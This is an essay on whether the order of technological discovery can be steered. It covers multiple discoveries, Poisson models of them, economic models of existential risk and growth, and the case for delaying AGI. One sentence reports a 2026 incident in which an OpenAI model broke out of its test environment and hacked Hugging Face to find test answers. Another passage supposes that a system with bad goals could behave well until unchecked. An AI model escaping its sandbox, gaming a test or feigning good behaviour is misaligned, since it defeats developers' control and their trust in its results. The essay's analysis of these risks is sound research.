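Differential development makes sense only if people have some control over when each ball comes out of the urn. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that people have very little. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor. They expect people to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses now.

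This position holds that somebody will eventually make every important invention, that an invention follows soon after its prerequisites, and that nobody can risk forgoing a technology that rivals might use. The first claim alone does not rule out steering the order of discovery because, like the technological completion conjecture, it leaves the dates open. Steering is impossible only if the dates are nearly fixed or if competition stops people from changing them.

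### Discoveries made more than once

The main evidence that technologies are inevitable and arrive at fixed dates is that people working separately keep making the same discoveries. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same process for smelting aluminum. On the same day in February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones.

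Sociologists call discoveries or inventions that two or more people make independently "multiples". Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 of them, collected largely from published histories of science and invention. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. In most of the 148 cases, the independent discoveries came within the same decade as each other, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*.

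In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 multiples that he and his colleague Elinor Barber had examined in detail. He went further than Ogburn and Thomas, arguing in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that the ones made only once are the cases that need explaining. One reason is that scientists often drop a project when somebody else publishes first, so several people may have been close to a discovery credited to one. Another is that Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and other scientists made the same discoveries without knowing about his.

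The weakness of these lists is that their compilers went looking for multiples. The lists leave out discoveries that only one person made, as well as those that nobody made. Merton (1963) recognized this problem in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that inevitability holds only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions", because historians usually don't know how many people worked on a problem and failed. He warned that if funders supported fewer people working on a problem, the discovery might become anything but inevitable, at least for a while.

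Suppose each team working on a problem has an independent 20% chance of solving it within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, with ten teams, 49% with three, and 20% with one. Merton was arguing against cuts to "wasteful" duplication, but the same arithmetic implies that someone who wanted to delay a discovery could do so by reducing the number of teams.

### What chance alone would produce

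The historian of science Derek de Solla Price pointed out in 1963 that chance could produce a pattern much like Merton's. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach up and grab one at random. Some apples get several hands and others get none. If the average number of hands per apple is μ, the chance that an apple gets exactly k of them is close to μ^k e^(−μ)/k!, which is the Poisson distribution. With μ = 1, it gives:

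| People who make the discovery | Share of possible discoveries |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three | 6% |
| Four or more | 2% |

About 26% of the apples are multiples, picked by more than one person, even though no apple is certain to be picked and 37% stay on the tree. One would therefore expect multiples if many people each had a small chance of success. They don't show that anything pulled those people toward a particular discovery at a particular time.

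Historians can't count the discoveries that nobody made, so they have to estimate the mean from the discoveries that people did make. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who developed Price's model and gathered much larger lists, used the multiples. In a Poisson distribution, the mean, μ, is three times the ratio of triple discoveries to doubles. Merton's 264 cases included 179 doubles and 51 triples, which gives μ = 3 × 51/179, or about 0.85. The model implies that people missed 43% of the possible discoveries, made 36% once and 21% more than once.

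That is a problem for the claim about dates but much less of one for inevitability, since the 43% is the chance of missing a discovery in a single period. If a missed discovery is just as easy to make in the next period, the chance of missing it twice is 18%, and three times 8%, so everything gets found eventually. But we can't tell from the counts how many years a period lasts, and the argument about steering depends on that.

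The model also fits less well than it first appears to. In a Poisson distribution, every pair of neighboring counts implies the same mean. Merton's 51 triples and 17 quadruples imply a mean of 1.33 (4 × 17/51), but his 17 quadruples and 6 quintuples imply 1.76, so his data contain more large multiples than the model predicts. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found the same excess in Merton's cases, in 1,434 cases that Simonton had collected, and in two modern datasets, one of protein structures and one of scientific papers.

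A natural explanation is that some discoveries attract many researchers and others hardly any. Suppose half of all possible discoveries are made 1.8 times on average and the other half 0.2 times, so that the overall average is still 1. The share of multiples rises only from 26% to 28%, but the share that nobody makes rises from 37% to 49%. Almost the same record of multiples can therefore occur with very different numbers of missed discoveries. Simonton ran into this problem when six versions of his simulation produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of missed discoveries. The 37% figure illustrates what chance can do and should not be treated as a measurement.

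Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable. They identify multiples by looking for influential papers that displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later researchers cited the new work and stopped citing the old. This method scales to millions of papers, but two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. One of their showcase examples is the structure of DNA, which they treat as discovered independently by James Watson and Francis Crick and by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data, so this is a poor example of independent discovery.

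The method can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) explains that if one of two twin papers cites the other, the standard citation index counts every paper that cites both as still relying on older work, which makes the twins look less original than they were.

### Counting ordinary ideas as well as famous ones

A better test starts from all the ideas in a field and counts how many had more than one discoverer. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers several such counts. Structural biologists deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared data bank before they publish it, so economists could see when two teams were working on the same one. That happened for 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists implies that about 2.5% of projects lost a race to somebody else. For American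 patents the figure is around 0.02%, based on 1,329 official disputes over who invented first, out of some 6.3 million successful applications.

Multiple invention is far more common among inventions that changed history. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* looks for rival efforts that were plausibly independent behind about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. It finds them for 105 inventions, and for 72 of those, or 38% of the full list, more than one effort succeeded or came close. The 105 include cases where a rival described a workable invention but nobody built it, such as a 1926 patent for a transistor that was almost certainly impossible to make with the materials of the time. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* says surveys show near-simultaneous invention for almost all significant technologies. That is hard to reconcile with Potter's 38%, although some of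 the other 62% may have had rivals who gave up when they heard that someone else had succeeded.

These results are compatible because important problems attract more people. In structural biology, far more teams work on proteins whose known features predict many citations. Clancy concludes that the main trunk of human knowledge is fairly secure against the loss of any one discoverer, but the twigs are not. The determinists' best point is that a technology that promises great wealth or military power belongs to the trunk.

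Clancy also turns these rates into waiting times. Suppose the person about to make a discovery drops it, and other people have a constant chance of making it in each later year:

| Yearly chance that somebody else makes it | Still unmade after 5 years | Still unmade after 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 88% | 60% | 27 years |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 7 years |
| 50% | 3% | Under 0.01% | 1 year |

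The first row is close to the measured rate for ordinary research. The second is Clancy's guess for an important idea, and the third is an invented figure for a well-funded race. A constant yearly chance is a crude assumption, since a missed idea may become easier to find as knowledge around it grows, or harder to notice as researchers move on.

Periods of isolation give some idea of the real delays. During the First World War, when journals were late to cross enemy lines, the research topics of scientists on the two sides grew less similar every year. After the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on it.

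### When is a technology ready?

The gaps between recorded multiples look shorter. In about a fifth of Merton's 264 cases, the discoveries came within a year of each other, though in about a third they were spread over ten years or more. But the record is biased toward short gaps. After a discovery becomes public, the people best able to repeat it read about it and work on something else, so a long gap can appear in the record only if the first discovery stayed hidden or went unnoticed.

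By 1781 Cavendish had found the relation between voltage and current now called Ohm's law, but his notebooks stayed hidden, and Georg Ohm published the law in 1827. Cavendish had measured currents by giving himself electric shocks. A determinist can fairly reply that the battery and the galvanometer came after his work, and that Ohm followed the galvanometer by only a few years. On that reading, the discovery was possible in 1781 and became ready only in the 1820s. But "ready" then means something like "easy enough that several people will soon do it", which makes the claim that inventions arrive when they are ready close to true by definition.

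Barnett and colleagues give a date for readiness in one case. From Nvidia's revenue, they infer that enough computing power to train a model at the level of GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This short lag shows a tight link between the two technologies. But the supply of computing power resulted from spending decisions, which leaves open whether people could have made both technologies arrive earlier or later.

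Their example of the jet engine has the same problem. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly first ran their engines about a month apart in 1937. But Whittle had applied for a patent in 1930 and spent years without serious funding. If the British government had backed him at once, the two engines might not have run so close together.

The other evidence for a fixed sequence comes from societies that developed apart. Barnett and colleagues note that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency, bureaucracies and the number zero after more than 10,000 years of separation. This is good evidence that certain inventions are very likely in the long run, but poor evidence about when they will arrive, since writing appeared in Mesoamerica more than 2,000 years later than in Mesopotamia. The order varied as well. *Technocalvinism*, by Drago, points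 out that Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built a paved road more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to the lack of draft animals, but Drago doubts that explanation because people can push a wheelbarrow.

### Competition as a selector

Even if discovery dates are not fixed, competition might keep anyone from changing them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has worked out how this could happen. He complains that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of dismissal, and he separates the claims it covers. Some are about autonomy, or how far technology develops regardless of what people want, and others are about technology's power to shape society. Someone could believe that railroads transformed every country that built them and also that each country was free not to build them. Whether the order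 of discovery can be steered depends on autonomy.

Dafoe treats both as matters of degree, and he argues that determinists and their critics can each be right at a different scale. The critics' view fits a study of one laboratory, where people argue over designs and could have chosen differently, while the determinists' view fits a comparison of continents over several centuries, in which armies everywhere took up guns.

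He calls his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Societies adopt different technologies and organize themselves differently, and some of these choices make them richer or stronger in war. Societies that make such choices expand, while their rivals copy them, submit to them or disappear. Eventually the survivors have similar technology, even if none of them wanted it. This process favors technologies that give a society an advantage over its neighbors, whether or not they are good for humanity as a whole. It could therefore lead every country to a technology that all of them would have preferred to leave in the urn.

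The mechanism has little force without rivals. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, at peace and mostly closed to foreigners, did little to improve its guns for two centuries, then modernized quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. The pressure is also weak if the advantage is small, slow to arrive or available by other means. Barnett and colleagues accept much of this. They think countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, whereas nothing substitutes for nuclear weapons. They give little weight to the absence of human cloning because cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage.

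How long a country can wait to adopt a technology depends heavily on the size of the advantage it gives. Suppose two equal economies each grow at 2% a year, and one adopts a technology that the other refuses. If the technology adds one percentage point to growth, the adopter is 10% larger after a decade and takes about 71 years to become twice as large. If it adds ten points, the adopter is 60% larger after five years and twice as large in a little over seven. A government could hold out for a generation in the first case and perhaps for a few years in the second. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to be closer to the second case. If they are right about its economic effects, competition leaves countries the least time to delay the technologies with the highest stakes.

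Drago objects that the argument has narrowed from all technologies to those with a decisive advantage, and that it has become unfalsifiable, because if people give a technology up, it can't have been decisive. The argument has narrowed, but it can avoid circularity if someone estimates the advantage before seeing whether countries hold back, as in the growth example.

Kulveit, an AI researcher, raises a different objection, that the determinists assume humanity's present inability to act together is permanent. Selection works only among rivals who can't make and enforce agreements. An agreement that held, whether or not one is likely, would remove the competitive pressure even if the technology stayed the same.

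Competition also selects only among technologies that somebody already has. Before that, governments and companies have to guess which research will pay off, and they often guess wrong. The jet engine would have been a military advantage in 1930 too, but Whittle couldn't get funding for it then. Competition therefore explains which capabilities the leading powers will share in a century much better than which of two capabilities will come first in the next ten years.

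### How many years are left to work with

Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology, and deny only that they can forgo it. A delay can be enough for differential development, depending on the length of the gap it shortens and the danger in each year of that gap.

In the earlier example, with a 15-year gap and a 2% risk each year, delaying the dangerous technology by one year raises the chance of survival only from 74% to 75%. But if the gap is three years and the risk is 20% a year, the same delay raises it from 51% to 64%. Even if a race allows only a short delay, that delay may therefore improve the chance of survival substantially, provided the defense isn't delayed by a year as well.

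One participant acting alone would struggle to gain even that year. If 20 laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of reaching a dangerous capability in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 88%. If one laboratory drops out, the chance falls to 86%. The determinists are right that one company's restraint hardly changes the date in a crowded field.

An extra team makes much more difference in a neglected field. If only one team is working on a protective technology and has a 3% chance of success each year, the median wait is 23 years. A second, equally good team cuts it to 11. Multiple independent discoveries are therefore much stronger evidence against being able to slow a popular technology than against being able to speed up a neglected one. Military and economic competition also does little to speed up defenses that protect everyone equally, such as a vaccine that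 a country's rivals could use too, so there is no reason to expect these defenses to arrive as soon as they are possible.

Clancy's findings also put a limit on this. The discoveries most likely to go unmade for decades are those whose importance nobody sees in advance, so a funder can't deliberately pick them either. A defense that everybody can see is valuable, and that has money in it, will probably attract many people without help. Funders have the most room to steer with defenses whose value a few people can already see but which nobody has much reason to pay for.

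## The view that faster progress across the board is safer

Governments that can't choose which technology comes first may still be able to change how fast all technologies arrive, for instance by spending more or less on research. Some economists argue that faster progress across the board is safer, because much of the danger lies in the years after a threat appears and before there is protection against it, and faster progress shortens that period.

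In the earlier two-technology example, an attack becomes possible in year 10 and the defense arrives in year 25, which leaves a 74% chance of survival. If all research goes twice as fast, the dates become year 5 and year 12.5, so the gap shrinks from 15 years to 7.5 and the chance of survival rises to 86%. If all research goes half as fast, the gap is 30 years and the chance falls to 55%. Speeding up all research shortens the gap without anyone having to know which of the two technologies is the weapon.

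A pause works differently from a slowdown, and its effect depends on when it comes. If it ends before the attack is possible, it delays both technologies equally and leaves the gap unchanged. If a ten-year pause starts after the attack has become possible, the gap grows to 25 years and the chance of survival drops to 60%. This is a problem because people are most likely to call for a pause once they can see the danger.

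### Fewer years at each level of danger

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) turns this reasoning into a general model. The model starts from the hazard rate, δ, which is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe if none has happened yet. In the simplest version, δ depends only on the level of technology, A. The cumulative risk, X, is the sum of the hazard over all future years, and the chance of survival is e^(−X).

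A world that keeps progressing passes through every level of technology once, so X depends on how long it stays at each:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress at level A. Doubling the speed everywhere halves X, so the chance of survival rises to its square root, which is how 74% becomes 86%.

If the hazard eventually falls toward zero fast enough, the total hazard over time, X, is finite, and any acceleration reduces it. If it doesn't, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain, so a temporary acceleration can't make the long-run odds worse. Permanent stagnation also makes catastrophe certain in this model, because even a small yearly hazard adds up without limit if it never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough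 repeats one would presumably end in catastrophe.

Even when catastrophe is certain, acceleration can do harm by bringing it sooner. A world with a constant hazard of 0.01% a year lasts 10,000 years on average, compared with 1,000 years at 0.1%.

The simple model gives no reason to think the hazard will ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that anyone who favored acceleration based on this model alone would be relying on "blind hope".

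### Why richer people might buy more safety

Aschenbrenner (2019), in an earlier paper also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, offered a reason, and the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford issued a later version in 2020. The hazard in that model is

δ = δ̄ C^ε / H^β

where C is the world's total consumption, H is its total output of safety goods (anything from pollution controls to nuclear treaties), and δ̄ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β how strongly safety goods lower it. If consumption and safety both double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β).

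When ε is smaller than β, the hazard falls even if the share of resources going to safety never changes. When ε is larger, safety has to grow faster than consumption to keep the hazard from rising. With ε = 1.5 and β = 1, for example, safety has to increase by a factor of 2.8 each time consumption doubles. If ε is too far above β and research yields less and less, nothing can avert catastrophe.

As people in the model get richer, they shift workers and scientists toward safety because extra consumption matters less to them. Economists describe this with a number called γ. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ, so it halves if γ is 1 and falls to a quarter if γ is 2. Staying alive doesn't lose its value in the same way, so richer people will give up more consumption for it. According to the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023),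 a year of life in the United States is worth about six times average yearly consumption. If consumption doubled, his formula would raise that multiple to 13 with γ = 2, but only to 6.7 with γ = 1.

The 2024 revision drops the two kinds of research and uses a simpler hazard:

δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

A now stands for the most the world could consume with its current technology, and x is the share of this that it does consume, between 0 and 1. People give up the rest for safety, by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky ways of producing goods. The exponent α measures how fast the hazard rises with technology if x stays the same, and β measures how fast it falls as people give up consumption. If α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology without changing x doubles the hazard. If people instead keep their old level of consumption and spend the whole gain on safety, x halves and the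 hazard falls to half its original level.

A planner chooses x to get the best balance of consumption and survival. While the world is poor, the planner sets x at 1 and the hazard rises as technology advances. Later the planner cuts x fast enough to bring the hazard down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution that grows and then shrinks as countries get richer. The result holds for any discount rate, although a planner who discounts the future heavily starts cutting x later.

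In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving from now on is 65%. They chose the inputs partly to make a clear graph, so the numbers are illustrative. If all technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, but the risk over the following decade would rise from about 1.1% to 1.3%. People living through the jump would see only the added danger, because the benefit comes from skipping ten years of risk.

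The simulated hazard also falls by only 0.4% a year in the long run, so it takes about 170 years to halve, and more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. A lasting acceleration therefore reduces risk far more than a single leap. If growth doubled permanently from 2% to 4% a year, the chance of survival would rise from 65% to at least 81%.

### When the hazard doesn't fall fast enough

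Survival in the 2024 model requires β > α and γ > 1. If β is no larger than α, the world can't reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all its gains on safety. It could then survive only by letting consumption fall to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner count as another way of destroying civilization.

If γ is less than 1, people keep wanting more consumption so strongly that the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is still too slow for X to be finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. But such estimates come from people's ordinary choices about money, and the model applies them to a world many times richer than ours.

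Whether people spend more on safety as they get richer is partly an empirical question. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that the steep rise in research spending on alternative energy can be read as a shift toward safety. For existential risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate of about $100 million in dedicated spending in 2020, little more than a millionth of world consumption. They consider this a large underestimate because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work on smaller disasters. Three centuries ago the figure was zero, so the increase fits the theory, even though the amount is tiny.

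If the world has to cross a peak in risk anyway, going faster cuts the time spent at every level of risk, however high the peak is. In that case, a commenter in the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* is wrong to suspect that speeding up stops making sense if the peak is high enough. But a high peak is a good reason to look for a way around it, such as developing defenses first.

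### When the danger comes from discovery itself

So far the danger has been a state risk, which builds up while the world stays at some level of technology. Bostrom's urn suggests a transition risk instead, because the dangerous moment is the draw. To cover both, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well:

δ = δ̄ A^α Ȧ^ζ x^β

With x fixed, doubling the speed halves the time spent on any stretch of technology but multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ, so the total risk of the stretch is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). The total risk halves when ζ is 0, which is the pure state risk from before, stays the same when ζ is 1, and doubles when ζ is 2.

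In the plain urn, ζ = 1. Drawing 1,000 balls carries the same risk whether it takes a decade or a century, so changing the pace doesn't help and only stopping does. ζ could be above 1 if running many experiments at once overwhelms the people who are supposed to check them.

If a planner responds to the risk, acceleration can help even when ζ is well above 1. The threshold rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's numbers, but only once the world has begun to give up consumption for safety. In the simulation, that is about 25 years away. The formula also assumes that one safety effort covers every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but protective equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own.

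The newest revision is more guarded than the first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a version with the same title, conclude that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, adds that if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, the safest rate is finite, though still above zero as long as there is any state risk. The commentary concludes that people should outrun risk rather than slow down, but that doesn't follow, because a positive rate can be lower than today's.

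Suppose that at today's speed a stretch of technology carries a cumulative state risk of 0.1 and a transition risk of 0.4, and that ζ is 2 for the transition part. The chance of getting through is e^(−0.5), or 61%. Going half as fast doubles the state risk and halves the transition risk, and the chance rises to 67%. If the two starting figures were swapped, going twice as fast would give the same improvement, and the model can't be used to determine which case we are in.

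Reaching a single dangerous transition sooner avoids only the state risk of the years before it. Suppose the transition carries a 10% risk and the state risk is 0.1% a year. Going ahead now gives a 90% chance of survival. Waiting ten years adds about 1% of state risk, so it is worthwhile if ten years of preparation can bring the 10% below about 9.1%. That reduction seems easy to achieve if people know how to prepare, but impossible if they don't.

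### Jones on when to stop

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, starts from the same falling value of extra consumption but reaches much more cautious conclusions about growth. He shows that as the value of life rises, a society may prefer safety to further growth, and the best rate of consumption growth can fall well below what is feasible, sometimes to zero. One version of the model is a game of Russian roulette in which every new technology carries some chance of disaster. If γ is above 1, the best policy is to grow up to a certain level and then stop.

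Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a formula for the level of wealth at which a planner would stop advancing technology. If each doubling of technology carries a 0.7% chance of catastrophe, a planner with γ = 1.5 would stop at about 2,600 times the wealth at which life is barely worth living, one with γ = 2 at about 100 times, and one with γ = 3 at about 14 times.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, Jones asks how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. A year of life is worth six years' consumption today, so a 1% chance of losing everything costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, the value of life rises, and they should stop when it reaches ten years' consumption. The answer depends enormously on γ:

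| γ | How long to run the AI | Consumption afterward | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the cost is 12% of consumption and the best choice is never to start, for every γ in the table. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up", and the drop from 40 years to none shows how much the result depends on them. The main exception to this caution is AI that also helps people live longer. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so Jones finds that they can justify large risks.

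Jones asks how much risk is worth taking for wealth, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask what speed gives the least risk. Their main factual disagreement is about the effects of stopping. In Jones's AI model, a world that switches the AI off faces no further danger. If that world would still face nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and AI could reduce those risks, then stopping gives up a safety benefit that Jones leaves out.

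### Does protection keep up?

The argument for faster progress across the board assumes that protection speeds up too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample, in which safety improves with time and not with technology. The hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. The world has a chance of surviving if A grows slower than linearly, but catastrophe is certain if A grows faster than that.

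The two-technology example shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose research goes twice as fast and the attack arrives in year 5, but the defense depends on treaties and inspectors that won't be ready until year 25. The gap grows to 20 years, and the chance of survival falls from 74% to 67%. The defense doesn't have to speed up as much as the attack, though, because the gap is no longer than before if the defense arrives by year 20.

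People may also become safer as they get used to a technology. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, imagined growth stopping for 1,000 years and expected the hazard to drop to nearly zero, whereas the model would keep it constant. Suppose the hazard in a frozen world starts at 0.1% a year and halves every 50 years as people learn to manage the technology they have. The chance of surviving forever is then about 93%, so stagnation would not make catastrophe inevitable. How much safety comes from experience and how much from new inventions probably matters more to this debate than any of the exponents.

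The philosopher David Thorstad raised a different objection to the earlier model. According to a forum *Summary* of his *High risk, low reward*, the model treats consumption as the source of danger, but the worst risks plausibly come from technology, and cutting consumption might do little to reduce them. In the 2024 version, the hazard does depend on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this version survives the criticism. But it still assumes that giving up enough consumption can make any technology safe.

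There is also no planner. Safety from extinction benefits every country, including those that pay nothing for it, so each government has a reason to spend too little. If governments act as if survival were worth a tenth of what the planner thinks, and the simulation's other numbers stay the same, they start to give up consumption about 80 years later, and the chance of survival falls from 65% to roughly 10%.

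Even then, faster growth would help, because these governments still become more careful as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that underspending alone isn't a reason to slow down. Slow government response is the better reason, because if officials need 15 years to respond to a threat however rich their country is, doubling the speed of research doesn't shorten that delay.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing companies that choose their own balance between speed and safety, and find that this balance depends on market structure, resources and institutions. More wealth may not improve the balance if the companies spend it on the race. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a scenario in which an advanced AI's values become fixed before anyone realizes that growing consumption is raising the risk of extinction.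 The safety spending expected to reduce that risk might then never happen.

### Speed and direction

These results about acceleration all concern progress in every field at once. The newsletter post *AI acceleration* uses the 2024 paper to argue that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all, but speeding up AI alone also changes the order in which technologies arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their result doesn't cover bringing some technologies forward without the rest, and that it isn't an argument against regulating risky ones.

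They also accept that well-aimed safety work can be worth its cost. They cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending would cut the risk of catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. If the risk is 0.1% a year, bringing all the world's technology forward by one year would provide about the same benefit. The spending would be about 0.06% of the decade's consumption.

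Two recent papers apply the distinction between state and transition risk to a single AI company. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes the company divides its computing power among improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. Slower improvement prolongs exposure to each model but gives safety researchers more time before the next one. It makes catastrophe more likely if the researchers learn nothing in that time and there is some state risk, and less likely if all the risk is transition risk and their work is productive. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

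In Gan's main scenario, the company can also cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% by moving computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start. It still reaches every level of capability on the original date. The 75% figure comes from a forecasting group's judgment.

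## The case for delaying AGI until countries can coordinate

People who want to delay AGI usually see its danger as a transition risk, which better preparation might reduce. The argument for delay has four premises:

1. Building AGI, and the superintelligence that would probably follow it, carries a large transition risk.
2. This risk falls as people learn more about making AI safe and as countries get better at coordinating.
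3. Safety knowledge and coordination both improve with time, provided that people use the time to improve them.
4. While the world waits, other dangers add up more slowly than this risk falls.

Hardin (2026), in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, presents a well-known recent version of the conclusion. The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable and the public accepts it. Someone could sign the call because of the first premise alone. But if people learned nothing during the delay, the conditions would never be met and the prohibition would be permanent.

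### Evidence for the premises

McAleese (2022) guessed in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would cut that by about one percentage point. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes carry a risk of only about 0.0001% a year. War and engineered pandemics are much more dangerous, so whether delay reduces total risk depends mainly on them.

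Suppose r is the transition risk if the world builds superintelligence in year t, h is the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, and safe superintelligence would end those other dangers. The chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is then (1 − r)e^(−ht). Waiting another year improves this chance if r falls by more than h(1 − r) that year. If r is 50% and h is 0.1%, r must fall by more than 0.05 percentage points. McAleese guesses that it would fall by 1 percentage point a year, which is 20 times that threshold.

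Steady progress is optimistic, since researchers may solve the easy problems first. If r starts at 50% and halves every ten years instead, the best time to go ahead depends heavily on the other dangers:

| Other existential risk per year | Best wait | AI risk at that point | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 years | 1.4% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 29 years | 7% | 81% |
| 1% | 20 years | 13% | 72% |
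| 3% | 7 years | 30% | 56% |

Going ahead at once gives a 50% chance of survival in every row. In the first row, waiting ten years raises that chance to 74%, so more than half the benefit of a 51-year wait comes in the first decade.

The evidence for a large transition risk is mostly expert judgment. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at everything. Incidents with existing systems also provide some evidence. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, while looking for the answers to a test. This is good evidence that developers can't fully control their models, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

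The most useful evidence for the second premise would be safety methods that keep working as models become more capable. A good record on today's models isn't enough, because a capable system with bad goals might behave well until it no longer had to. The third premise depends partly on which models researchers can study. McAleese points out that experiments are more likely to be relevant if they use the same techniques as the eventual superintelligence, so ten years of studying obsolete models might teach researchers less than two years of studying models built with those techniques. Coordination also doesn't improve automatically, and could get worse.

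The fourth premise requires estimates of risks that have never materialized and may not stay constant. If existing AI already helps people design pathogens, the yearly risk could rise during a pause even though AI did not advance.

### Carlsmith on capability restraint

Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) examines these trade-offs carefully. Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks safe development depends on people's ability to make each new level of AI safe, to judge how risky it is, and to hold back or steer development when safety requires it. He calls the last of these "capability restraint".

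A single company can restrain itself by "burning a lead", which means getting ahead of its rivals and using the extra time to work on safety. This is simple because nobody else has to agree, but a company with a six-month lead gets only six months. A company can also drop out of the race and publish safety research, although the companies still racing pose much the same danger as before. Collective restraint, through domestic regulation or agreements between countries, can last longer. Carlsmith thinks domestic regulation is more promising than agreements between rival countries, but he is fairly pessimistic even about domestic regulation.

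He also questions the usual description of an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. To see what follows, suppose your country values a world it leads at 100, a shared order at 70, a world its rival leads at 40 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each has an even chance of coming first:

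| | Rival rushes | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Your country rushes | 33 | 50 |
| Your country holds back | 16 | 63 |

Each country does best to match its rival, whether that means rushing to build AGI or holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Cooperation is easier in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma because neither side wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But a country that expects its rival to rush has reason to rush too, which can start a race that neither wanted.

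The result depends on the second premise, though. If holding back reduced the risk of extinction only to 40%, mutual restraint would be worth 42, less than the 50 from rushing alone, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Agreement is therefore easier if governments believe that delay would make AI safer. A government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway.

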